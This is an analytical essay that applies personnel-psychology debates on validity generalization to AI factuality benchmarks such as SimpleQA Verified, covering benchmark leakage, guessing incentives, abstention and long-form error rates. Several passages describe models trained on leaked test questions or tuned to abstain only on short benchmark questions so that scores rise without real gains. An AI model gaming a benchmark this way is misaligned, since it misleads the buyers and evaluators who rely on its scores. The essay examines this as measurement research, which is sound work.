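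The stronger claim also has a logical gap. *Is it also time to revisit situational specificity* (2023) recounts a 1986 objection by James and colleagues. Artefacts will explain the variation between studies if validity is the same everywhere, but they can also seem to explain it when validity differs. James and colleagues later showed that artefacts can be correlated with features of the setting. For example, a badly run company might have careless supervisors who give unreliable ratings, and might also give able workers little chance to do better than others. Correcting for the unreliable ratings could then remove a real difference between workplaces along with the artefact.

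Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017), in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, examined 741 sets of pooled results from 24 articles. When they looked at more narrowly defined groups of studies, the unexplained variation fell by an average of 73%, which suggests that much of it had come from real differences between the groups. Only 4.6% of the sets met their strict standard for generalizing. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017), in *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization*, answered that this criticism misunderstood what validity generalization is. But DeGeest and Schmidt, who support validity generalization, cite corrected validities for cognitive ability that range from .39 in unskilled jobs to .74 in the most mentally demanding ones. An employer could infer from these figures that the test would be of some use in a new job, but would need to know the type of job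 to say how much.

### The estimates of 1998 and the revision of 2022

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They estimated a validity of .51 both for cognitive ability tests and for structured interviews, which have standardised questions and scoring. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues re-examined how such estimates were derived and concluded that many were too high. The table shows how four of the 1998 figures were derived from the average observed correlation, and then gives the revised estimates.

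| Method | Observed | Corrected for unreliable ratings | Also corrected for range restriction (1998 figure) | Revised estimate (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability tests | .28 | .36 | .51 | .31 |
| Structured interviews | .28 | .37 | .51 | .42 |
| Unstructured interviews | .21 | .27 | .38 | .19 |
| Integrity tests | .25 | .35 | .41 | .31 |

The revised estimates differ from the earlier ones partly because they draw on additional studies. For cognitive ability, dropping the correction for range restriction accounts for .15 of the .20 fall. The other .05 comes from including a wider range of studies, such as those of jobs at every level of complexity, while the 1998 figure used only medium-complexity jobs. For structured interviews, a newer set of studies with a higher average correlation offset part of the fall from dropping the correction.

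The old figure for cognitive ability came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had tried out in hundreds of workplaces. Hunter didn't have the standard deviation of applicants' scores, so he used the standard deviation for employees pooled across all the jobs. This was about 1.5 times the average standard deviation within a single job, and adjusting for that ratio raised the figure from .36 to .51.

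About 80% of these studies were concurrent, and in the others employers never saw the applicants' scores. Nobody had been hired on the test under study, so any selection on it was indirect. By the formula for indirect selection in the previous section, hiring the top half of applicants on some other measure could produce Hunter's ratio only if that measure correlated .93 with the test. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues found between different kinds of selection measure were around .50. They also had a later set of 264 studies from the same programme, in which the ratio was only 1.06.

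For other methods, the mistake was usually to calculate the ratio from studies that tested applicants, the only ones that can supply it, and then apply it to every study. The 1998 figure for structured interviews depends on a ratio taken from 14 of 245 interview studies. In a European analysis of ability tests, a ratio of 1.61 from 20 studies helped to raise the average validity from .29 to .62, although 78% of the 120 studies had tested current employees and had not involved the kind of selection being corrected for.

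Some analysts had no ratio and inferred one from the share of applicants hired, as if employers had chosen on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues show that this estimate can be far off, using data from 174 American colleges and universities. On average, these schools admitted 62% of applicants. If they had chosen only on the SAT, an admissions test, the ratio would have been 1.54, but the true average was 1.2.

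They kept the correction where they trusted the data behind it, as in one analysis of integrity tests, where they raised the estimate slightly, from .41 to .44. A second analysis, also covering about 7,000 people, gave .18. The revised figure of .31 is an average of these two very different results, and nobody has managed to explain the difference.

### What the critics replied

Sackett and colleagues preferred to make no correction when the necessary information was missing, because they considered a small underestimate better than a large overestimate. An article published by SIOP summarizes this as "when in doubt, don't correct". Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the advice and described settings in which the range of scores would be much narrower among current employees than among applicants. *It takes more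 than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* suggests one such setting. Employers have long relied on ability tests in hiring, so they may well have used one to choose the people studied.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, added that hiring is only one of the things that narrow the range of workers in a job. Employers also dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones, and people move towards jobs that suit them. The manual for the General Aptitude Test Battery reports a standard deviation for every sample, so in their view Sackett and colleagues had relied on an argument about what ought to happen when data were available. They also rejected the preference for caution, since "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates".

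Sackett and colleagues answered in two articles. *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) favours correcting whenever the information exists, and says that the settings Oh, Le and Roth describe are too uncommon to make up most past studies. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) deals with the data from the manual. Other researchers had gone back to the technical reports behind Hunter's analysis and found less restriction than he did. Applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce, and after an adjustment for this the ratio is about 1.16.

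This seems to me the most informative number in the dispute.

Applying this correction to the .36 for medium-complexity jobs gives a validity of about .41. So Ones and Viswesvaran have a point that some correction is needed where data exist, but the data don't support a validity of .51.

The critics also argued that predictive and concurrent studies give similar coefficients, which would suggest similar range restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that predictive studies in which employers used the test for hiring have to be counted separately. In the 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues, ability tests had an average observed validity of .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies that didn't use the test for hiring, and .26 in predictive studies that did.

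Estimates from more recent data are lower still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an observed validity of .16 and a corrected validity of .22. In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen (2023) goes further than Sackett and colleagues and calls any use of corrected validities for selection dubious. Morris (2023), in a review of methods, makes the more moderate complaint that analysts often correct validities without enough evidence that their data meet the correction's assumptions.

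### Rules for factuality tests

For language models, a local validation study would correlate test scores with errors on real requests in one setting, such as a newsroom or a hospital. Showing that SimpleQA's validity generalizes would require many such studies in different settings.

Small samples will make a benchmark's validity seem to differ between settings even when it is the same. With twenty models and a true correlation of .50 in both settings, the observed correlation has a standard deviation of about .17 from sampling error alone, so one study might easily find .30 in newsrooms and another .70 in hospitals. That difference would not by itself show that the benchmark works better in hospitals.

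Personnel psychologists usually study different workers at each company, but researchers in every setting are likely to test the same twenty well-known language models. If one of those models does unusually well on SimpleQA and badly in use, it lowers the correlation in every study. The studies then share much of their sampling error and agree more closely than the formula predicts, so the fourth step of the method could leave no variation. That agreement would be good evidence that the result holds across settings for those twenty models, but almost no evidence that it holds for new models. Generalizing to new models requires studies that test different models, preferably from different developers and generations.

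Even a good set of studies wouldn't give a buyer an exact figure for how well a benchmark predicts errors in their own setting. Sackett and colleagues recommend using average validities as a guide to which predictors are most likely to be useful, and advise against treating them as estimates for any one workplace.

A low correlation among leading models could mean that the models are too similar or that the test is useless. To attribute it to similarity, a researcher needs the standard deviation of test scores in a known reference population. Knowing that developers discarded most of the models they trained isn't a substitute, just as you can't tell much about the range of students' SAT scores from a college's offer rate.

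The argument for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected may not carry over to models either. It depends on the test correlating only weakly with whatever employers used for hiring. But a buyer may shortlist models by an overall index that includes the factuality test, as Artificial Analysis's index includes AA-Omniscience. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if three tests correlate .25 with one another on average, each correlates .71 with their total. Choosing on such a total narrows the range of each test much more than choosing on an unrelated interview. Researchers can measure the effect by running weaker models on the same requests, so guessing at a correction is seldom justified.

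### A buyer with five candidates

Suppose a buyer is choosing among five leading systems whose error rates on a short factuality test have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and correlate only .10 with errors on the buyer's own requests. Correcting for range restriction raises this correlation to .20 if the reference population is every model on sale this year, with a standard deviation of 6 points. It raises the same correlation to .45 if the reference population is every model released in the past three years, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

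A buyer who would consider only the five shortlisted systems doesn't need to correct the correlation, but one who would also accept a cheaper or older model is choosing from a wider population. In either case, with only five systems, the 95% interval around the correlation of .10 runs from −.86 to .90.

A larger study can still help if the buyer considers the size of the differences it predicts as well as its validity coefficient. Suppose that across all models of the past three years, the share of false claims in use is 0.5 percentage points higher for every 10 additional points of test error, and that individual models vary around this line with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The correlation would be .88, higher than any validity in the hiring literature discussed here. Yet for two leading models whose test error rates are 4 points apart, the expected difference in false claims is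 only 0.2 points, and the model with the better score would make fewer errors in use about 64% of the time. For two models 20 points apart, the figure would be 96%.

These percentages hold only if the line is equally steep among the best models and the scatter around it is no larger. Neither is certain if developers have trained recent models to do well on this kind of test. The buyer can test the models on real requests, but would need a large sample to detect a difference of 0.2 points.

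## Checks on the tests themselves

The calculations so far assume that a model's factuality score is accurate. But the score may misrepresent even how well the model recalls facts if the test's answer key contains errors, or if the model has trained on the test's questions or picked up a habit that the scoring rewards.

### The audit behind SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues found that many of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions closely resembled one another, including 119 that asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. About a third of all questions wanted a date and another quarter a person's name, so being bad at dates probably lowered a model's SimpleQA score more than it would lower its accuracy in most uses. Other questions were ambiguous, or their sources disagreed. The table shows how Haas and colleagues turned the original set into SimpleQA Verified, with the F-score of Google's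 Gemini 2.5 Pro at each stage.

| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Drop near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Drop questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
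| Accept a range of answers for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Haas and colleagues removed 3,326 questions, only 145 of them because sources conflicted. Those 145 made up 12% of the questions left at that point, whereas OpenAI had estimated that about 3% of the full set was faulty. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier steps probably concentrated the faulty questions. When thinning out similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and good models tend to fail a question whose answer key is wrong.

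The grader also needed fixing. Haas and colleagues had it grade the same responses ten times each and read the ones it graded inconsistently. Some of the problems involved numbers. For example, the answer key listed 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, and the old grader marked 8,333 wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Under the new instructions, the grader must also ignore everything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the key. This makes sense for measuring recall, but a response can now give the right name, add a false detail about the person's career, and still be marked correct.

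Cleaning SimpleQA changed the results very little. The average score across 13 models was almost the same as on the original. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 3.5 to 4.4 points, perhaps because the difficulty filter had used GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model. Subtracting the reported changes from the new scores gives the original ranking. Only two pairs of neighbours swapped places, with DeepSeek R1 overtaking Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini overtaking Claude Sonnet 4. The rank correlation between the two versions is .99, so they should be about equally useful for predicting other results from these models.

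Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with search tools already score close to 100%, so Haas and colleagues recommend the test only for measuring recall from memory.

### Leaked questions

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect this in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and then kept writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

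The study covered four base models and 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Marking every leaked question wrong cut its average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. (That adjustment is harsh, since the model could presumably have answered some of those questions without having seen them.)

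TriviaQA, an older collection of trivia questions, was the benchmark in this study most like SimpleQA, and no model reproduced more than 0.3% of it. This is only weak reassurance, because a model can learn an answer from a leaked question without being able to recite the question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after exact copies are deleted from the training data, paraphrases, discussions and text generated by other models may still lead to the answer.

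Leaked test questions do not necessarily change how models rank. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, none of them a short factuality test. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. The rankings on the two versions correlated at .997, and no model moved more than three places. The method was able to detect leakage, since one model deliberately trained on the GSM8K test questions fell 17 places on that benchmark.

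Xiao and Cheng conclude that leakage raised the public models' scores by similar amounts. In their simulation, the models' order changed noticeably only when some models gained an advantage of about 16 percentage points. ERNIE seems to be a case of such unequal leakage. The 47 models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the results may not apply to models of 2026.

Paraphrasing would work poorly on SimpleQA in any case. A model that has learned from a leaked question that Michio Sugeno won the Rosenblatt Award will answer correctly however the question is worded. The model has learned the fact, but the benchmark is useful only as a sample of the many obscure facts a user might ask about, and if a model has been trained on the sample, its score will overstate how well it answers questions about the rest. New questions about equally obscure facts would reveal the gap.

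There is a little direct evidence of leakage in factuality tests. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified independently, suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the benchmark's questions. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, cites evidence of contamination in TruthfulQA and proposes generating new documents about invented people and companies for each test. This works when the model can read the documents, but not in a closed-book test, because no model could know the invented facts.

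Models with search can find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) logged every page that three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved and checked them for copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents found such copies for 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions. Two of the three answered all of those questions correctly, about 7 percentage points better than on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a real gain of that size would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall score, because it would affect so few questions. Restricting the search to pages from before SimpleQA's release also lowered scores, which suggests that other sites may hold copies, although Perplexity's date filter is incomplete.

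In some older tests, surface features of the answers can reveal which are correct, even without a leak. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, using six such features and no knowledge of the subject, could largely separate true from false answers in HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark. It would rate a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one about 97% of the time. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version has a milder form of this fault. SimpleQA avoids it because models must write their own answers.

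### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that common scoring rules encourage models to make things up. (OpenAI released the first version in 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.) Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to make errors on at least 20% of birthday questions. Errors on national capitals are rare because capitals appear often in the training text.

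Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but accuracy gives no credit for that. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-L(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, or

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for guessing is zero. A model that picks a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and it would earn none by declining to answer. A penalty raises the threshold, and the table shows the effect on a guess that is 30% likely to be right and on one that is 80% likely.

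| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

AA-Omniscience's Net Score uses a penalty of 1, so guessing pays above 50%. SimpleQA's F-score has no explicit penalty, but it does have a threshold. With *C* correct answers among *A* attempts on *N* questions, it equals 2*C*/(*N* + *A*). One more attempt raises it if

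$$p>\frac{C}{N+A}=\frac{F}{2}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F-score of 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified, so a guess raises its expected score whenever the guess has more than a 28% chance of being right. The threshold is lower for weaker models, so the F-score gives the least knowledgeable models the strongest incentive to guess.

Accuracy can be a very poor predictor of error rate, even on the same questions. Subtracting accuracy from the share of questions attempted gives an error rate for each of the 13 models Haas and colleagues tested. If every model had answered every question, accuracy and error rate would correlate at −1. The actual correlation is .18, with a 95% interval from −.41 to .67. Claude Opus 4, for example, answered 19% of questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55% correctly and 44% incorrectly.

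Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can decide whether to guess. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When they stated the scoring rule in the question, a version of the method improved the score at every penalty, including zero.

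The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues found that without the double check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. This is good evidence that leading models of late 2025 were overconfident on short questions. The experiment didn't measure whether the double check, or a stated penalty, reduces errors in longer work.

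Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI examined in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining, which encourages developers to build models that guess. OpenAI still released a successor to o4-mini that abstained on half of SimpleQA, so developers evidently weigh other things besides accuracy.

### Training a model to abstain

If a benchmark penalises wrong answers, a developer can also raise a model's Net Score without adding to its knowledge, by training it to say "I don't know" where it used to guess.

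The effect on long answers depends on what the model learned. It may have become better at recognising when it is unsure, and might therefore also leave a doubtful date out of a biography. Or it may have learned only to answer "I don't know" to brief questions about obscure people. A request for a biography isn't a brief question, and declining it entirely would be a poor response if the model knows most of the material. The biographies could then contain as many false dates as before, even though the benchmark score improved as much as in the first case.

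How often a model abstains depends on the prompt. When Epoch AI gave models the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch began adding an instruction that described the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch now reports accuracy under this instruction and has retired its old scores. The new scores are a cleaner measure of what models know, but they no longer show how readily a model admits ignorance, which seems more relevant to errors in real use.

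There is also evidence that models can get a fact right in isolation but fail to use it properly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. When asked for only the name, eight configurations of leading models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

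None of these studies tests the effect of abstention training directly. That would require training one copy of a model to abstain on short questions, leaving another copy alone, and counting the false claims in long answers from both.

Employers face the same uncertainty when applicants prepare for a test. Practising arithmetic may improve both applicants' scores and their work, but memorising the answers to a particular test improves only their scores. Applicants can also exaggerate on a personality questionnaire, for example by claiming that they are never late. If everyone exaggerates equally, the ranking stays the same, but if some exaggerate more, they rise in the ranking, and an employer who hires only the top few will hire a disproportionate number of them. A buyer who shortlists the models with the best factuality scores runs a similar risk. Unlike most applicants, developers can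 also run the benchmark on many versions of a model and release the one that scores best.

### Effects on the correlation with real errors

Faulty questions are the least damaging problem, provided they lower every model's score by about the same amount. The accuracies of the 13 models on SimpleQA Verified have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, while chance variation in a 1,000-question test has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. By the attenuation formula, that much noise would weaken a correlation between accuracy and real errors by less than 1%. The noise matters more when comparing models with similar scores, such as GPT-5 and o3, whose accuracies differ by 0.7 points.

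Leakage that raises every score equally makes all the models look better than they are but leaves the correlation with real errors unchanged. Unequal leakage and unequal coaching, where some developers train for the test more than others, are worse because they add score differences unrelated to errors in real use. Suppose scores would correlate .60 with freedom from errors if no developer trained for the test. If such training increases the variance of scores by half, and the added variance is unrelated to real errors, the correlation falls to .60/√1.5, or .49.

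A fault that affects both the test and the criterion can create a false correlation or inflate a real one. For example, if a study compares SimpleQA with another public benchmark, a model whose training data includes both will do well on both. Shared topics or a shared grader can have a similar effect.

Much of a real correlation between error rates on SimpleQA and in everyday use could come from models refusing to answer rather than answering more accurately. A chatbot that declines half of its users' requests will probably make fewer errors per request, and it may also have a low error rate on SimpleQA. Researchers can separate the two effects by counting errors only in attempted answers and reporting the refusal rate alongside.

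## Experiments comparing short questions with long answers

To test whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers, researchers can ask a model for the same fact, such as Einstein's date of birth, in both forms. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did this with a benchmark called SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering).

### The same facts, alone and together

The SLAQ questions come from 600 Wikipedia articles in 15 subject categories. Half the articles are popular and half are obscure, judged by page views. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions with one answer each, and one long question that asks for all five facts. The long question on the Punic Wars asks the model to cover when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with.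 The researchers checked all the questions and answers by hand and found errors in about 2% of them.

Sixteen open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered the 3,000 short questions one at a time and, separately, the 600 long ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded every fact against the reference answer. Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Models were either right in both formats or wrong in both on 73% to 78% of facts.

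Agreement of 75% sounds high, but much of it would arise by chance. Suppose a model gets 40% of facts right when asked alone and 35% right in long answers. If the two results were unrelated, it would be right both times on .40 × .35 = 14% of facts and wrong both times on .60 × .65 = 39%, which already makes 53%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 at that level and 1 when agreement is perfect:

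$$\kappa=\frac{.75-.53}{1-.53}=.47$$

The same three figures determine how often each combination occurs.

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | 25% | 15% |
| Wrong when asked alone | 10% | 50% |

In a long answer, this model would get right about 63% of the facts it got right when asked about them individually, and 17% of those it missed. A short answer is therefore useful but far from conclusive evidence about the same fact in a long one. Most of the agreement between short and long answers comes from facts the model gets wrong both times, as was the case for all 16 models in the study.

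Grading errors probably make the measured agreement between the two formats lower than the true agreement. Gemini's grades matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If every mismatch was Gemini's mistake, and its mistakes in the two formats were independent, the true agreement would be about 83% and kappa about .6.

SLAQ didn't include any leading models, which could score higher on agreement just by being more accurate. If a model were right 95% of the time in one format and 93% in the other, the two results would agree on 89% of facts even if the errors in each format were unrelated. SLAQ also measures agreement fact by fact within a single model, so the figure doesn't show how well short questions rank models.

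SLAQ counts a fact as wrong if the long answer omits it. The models gave fewer correct facts in long answers, but some of the facts counted as wrong may only have been omitted, so the result is weak evidence that the models stated more falsehoods.

### Position and streaks

Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. After four correct facts in a row, accuracy on the next one rose from 30% to 57%, and after three wrong ones it fell from 45% to 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that each additional request adds to the load on the model, and that a correct or incorrect answer makes another of the same kind more likely.

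Both patterns have simpler explanations. The later questions may be harder, since o3-mini could have started with the central facts about each topic and moved on to details. The study doesn't report accuracy by position for the same questions asked alone, which would show whether the later ones are harder. Shuffling the order of the five requests would also settle this.

Streaks can arise merely because a model knows some topics better than others. Suppose it gets 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. After four correct facts in a row, the topic is almost certainly popular, so the chance that the fifth is correct is 60%. After three wrong ones, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance that the next is correct is 24%. These figures are very close to what Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found, so the streaks they observed are poor evidence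 that one error causes another.

There is some evidence that models process short questions and long answers differently. Researchers switched off components one at a time in four small Qwen models to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its two answers depended on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one. A classifier using this similarity could tell the two cases apart about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

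### How researchers score long answers

SLAQ has a reference answer for every fact, but ordinary long answers don't, because the model chooses which facts to include. Researchers usually split such an answer into single claims, check each against a source, and report precision, the share of claims that the source supports. FActScore, a method from 2023, does this for biographies and checks every claim against the person's Wikipedia page. It can reject true claims that are missing from that page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

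*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to other subjects. Its LongFact benchmark has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, such as a request to describe the ghost orchid. Its scoring method, SAFE, uses a language model to split each answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, discard irrelevant ones, and check the rest with Google searches. SAFE agreed with human labels on 72% of 16,011 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right four times as often as the human annotators, so the human labels were unreliable. OpenAI later used both LongFact and FActScore to test GPT-5.

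Precision favours a model that writes very little. To counter this, LongFact also uses a score that depends on how many supported claims a reader would want, *K*. With *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims,

$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If *K* is 40, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores .60, while an answer with only five claims, all supported, scores .22.

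According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most work on long answers still measures precision this way, but a flat list of claims can't capture whether an answer puts events in the right order or covers what it should.

The checking also remains unreliable. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, had already checked. Where the two people agreed, they confirmed VeriScore's verdict on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Published shares of "false" claims are therefore probably too high, and "unsupported" is a more accurate word. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the models changed rank. A study that measured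 errors with such scores might find that a short test predicts them well with one source of evidence and badly with another.

### Longer answers from GPT-4o

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They checked each claim against Wikipedia and searched Google only if that failed. In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500, so the share of unsupported claims nearly doubled. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. (Length seems to matter for answers based on retrieved documents too, since *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that detailed answers pick up more unsupported material.)

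GPT-4o answered 61% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, but only 2% to 10% of its claims in the long answers lacked support. Even for this one model, no fixed formula could accurately convert the test error rate into a rate of false claims for every subject and answer length.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. The first was that early errors cause later ones. Neighbouring claims in a biography tended to be right or wrong together, but the correlation was only about .1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. They also put an error into the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the second sentence was 91.5% with the planted error and 92.0% without it. Across all the text after the first sentence, precision was 91.2% with the error and 90.8%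 without it.

One experiment tested whether a long preceding text lowers precision. GPT-4o wrote 200 words on a person's career after a section of 100 to 500 words on another part of the person's life. Precision in the career section stayed between about 92% and 93%, whatever the length of the earlier section.

The remaining explanation was that GPT-4o runs out of facts it knows well. The researchers compared 400 words about one part of a person's life, such as their career, with 400 words split equally between two parts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the text covered two parts. This fits their explanation but is indirect evidence. A longer section on one part also needs more obscure details, which a checker is less likely to find online even when they are true.

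SLAQ and the GPT-4o study disagree less than they seem to. SLAQ's streaks combine popular and obscure topics, so a correct answer partly indicates an easy topic. Zhao and colleagues removed differences between topics by comparing each claim with the average for its own biography, and found little remaining correlation. The falls in accuracy also have different causes, because GPT-4o could begin with the facts it knew best, while the models in SLAQ had to supply five facts that someone else had chosen.

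Evidence is still somewhat mixed on whether handling earlier requests makes it harder for a model to get later facts right. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues believe it does, but GPT-4o wrote equally accurate career sections regardless of how much came before them. However, the SLAQ models were much smaller and had to handle five requests, while GPT-4o had two. Giving GPT-4o the SLAQ questions in shuffled order would be a better comparison.

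If GPT-4o does choose its best-known facts first, short tests should predict errors best when users ask for particular facts. For example, a request for the founding dates of twelve named companies resembles twelve SimpleQA questions.

### From claims to whole responses

The earlier example of a response with thirty claims used a general formula. If each of *n* claims is false with probability *e*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

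$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If errors are independent, a response with 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of error, has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. That chance would be 18% if the error rate per claim were 1%, and 56% if it were 4%. A model that wrote only ten claims per response, each with a 2% chance of error, would also have errors in 18% of its responses. Comparing models by the share of their responses that contain errors can therefore favour models that write less over models that make fewer errors per claim.

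When errors cluster in certain topics, fewer responses contain one. Suppose that 2% of claims are false overall, but all the errors occur on a tenth of topics, where the model gets a fifth of its claims wrong. Nearly every response on those topics contains an error and no other response does, so about 10% of responses contain an error, instead of the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across topics.

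Errors in long answers cluster in some responses. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both claim-level and response-level results for two small models on 100 LongFact prompts. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B got 84.7% of its claims right and made an average of 23.3 claims per response. If errors were independent, only about 2% of its responses would be free of errors, but 32% were. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, independent errors would leave 9% of responses free of errors, but 38% were. Part of the gap arises because responses vary in length and short ones are more likely to contain no errors, but the models' accuracy probably also varied by topic.

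The average number of errors per response doesn't depend on clustering. MiMo-7B averaged 23.3 × .153, or about 3.6, errors per response. Since 68% of its responses had at least one error, each faulty response contained about 5.2 on average. This last figure can't be estimated from a short test, which doesn't show whether a model's errors will be spread across many answers or concentrated in a few.

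### Detectors trained on one format

If errors in short and long answers had the same signs in a model's internal activity, a detector trained on one format should work on the other. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* with probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity as it writes to estimate whether each name, date or citation is false. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false item as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUC of .50.

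Probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUC about .10 lower than probes trained on long answers when both were tested on long answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Training the short-answer probes on more examples improved them but did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers transferred better, and their AUC on short answers was less than .05 below that of probes trained on short answers.

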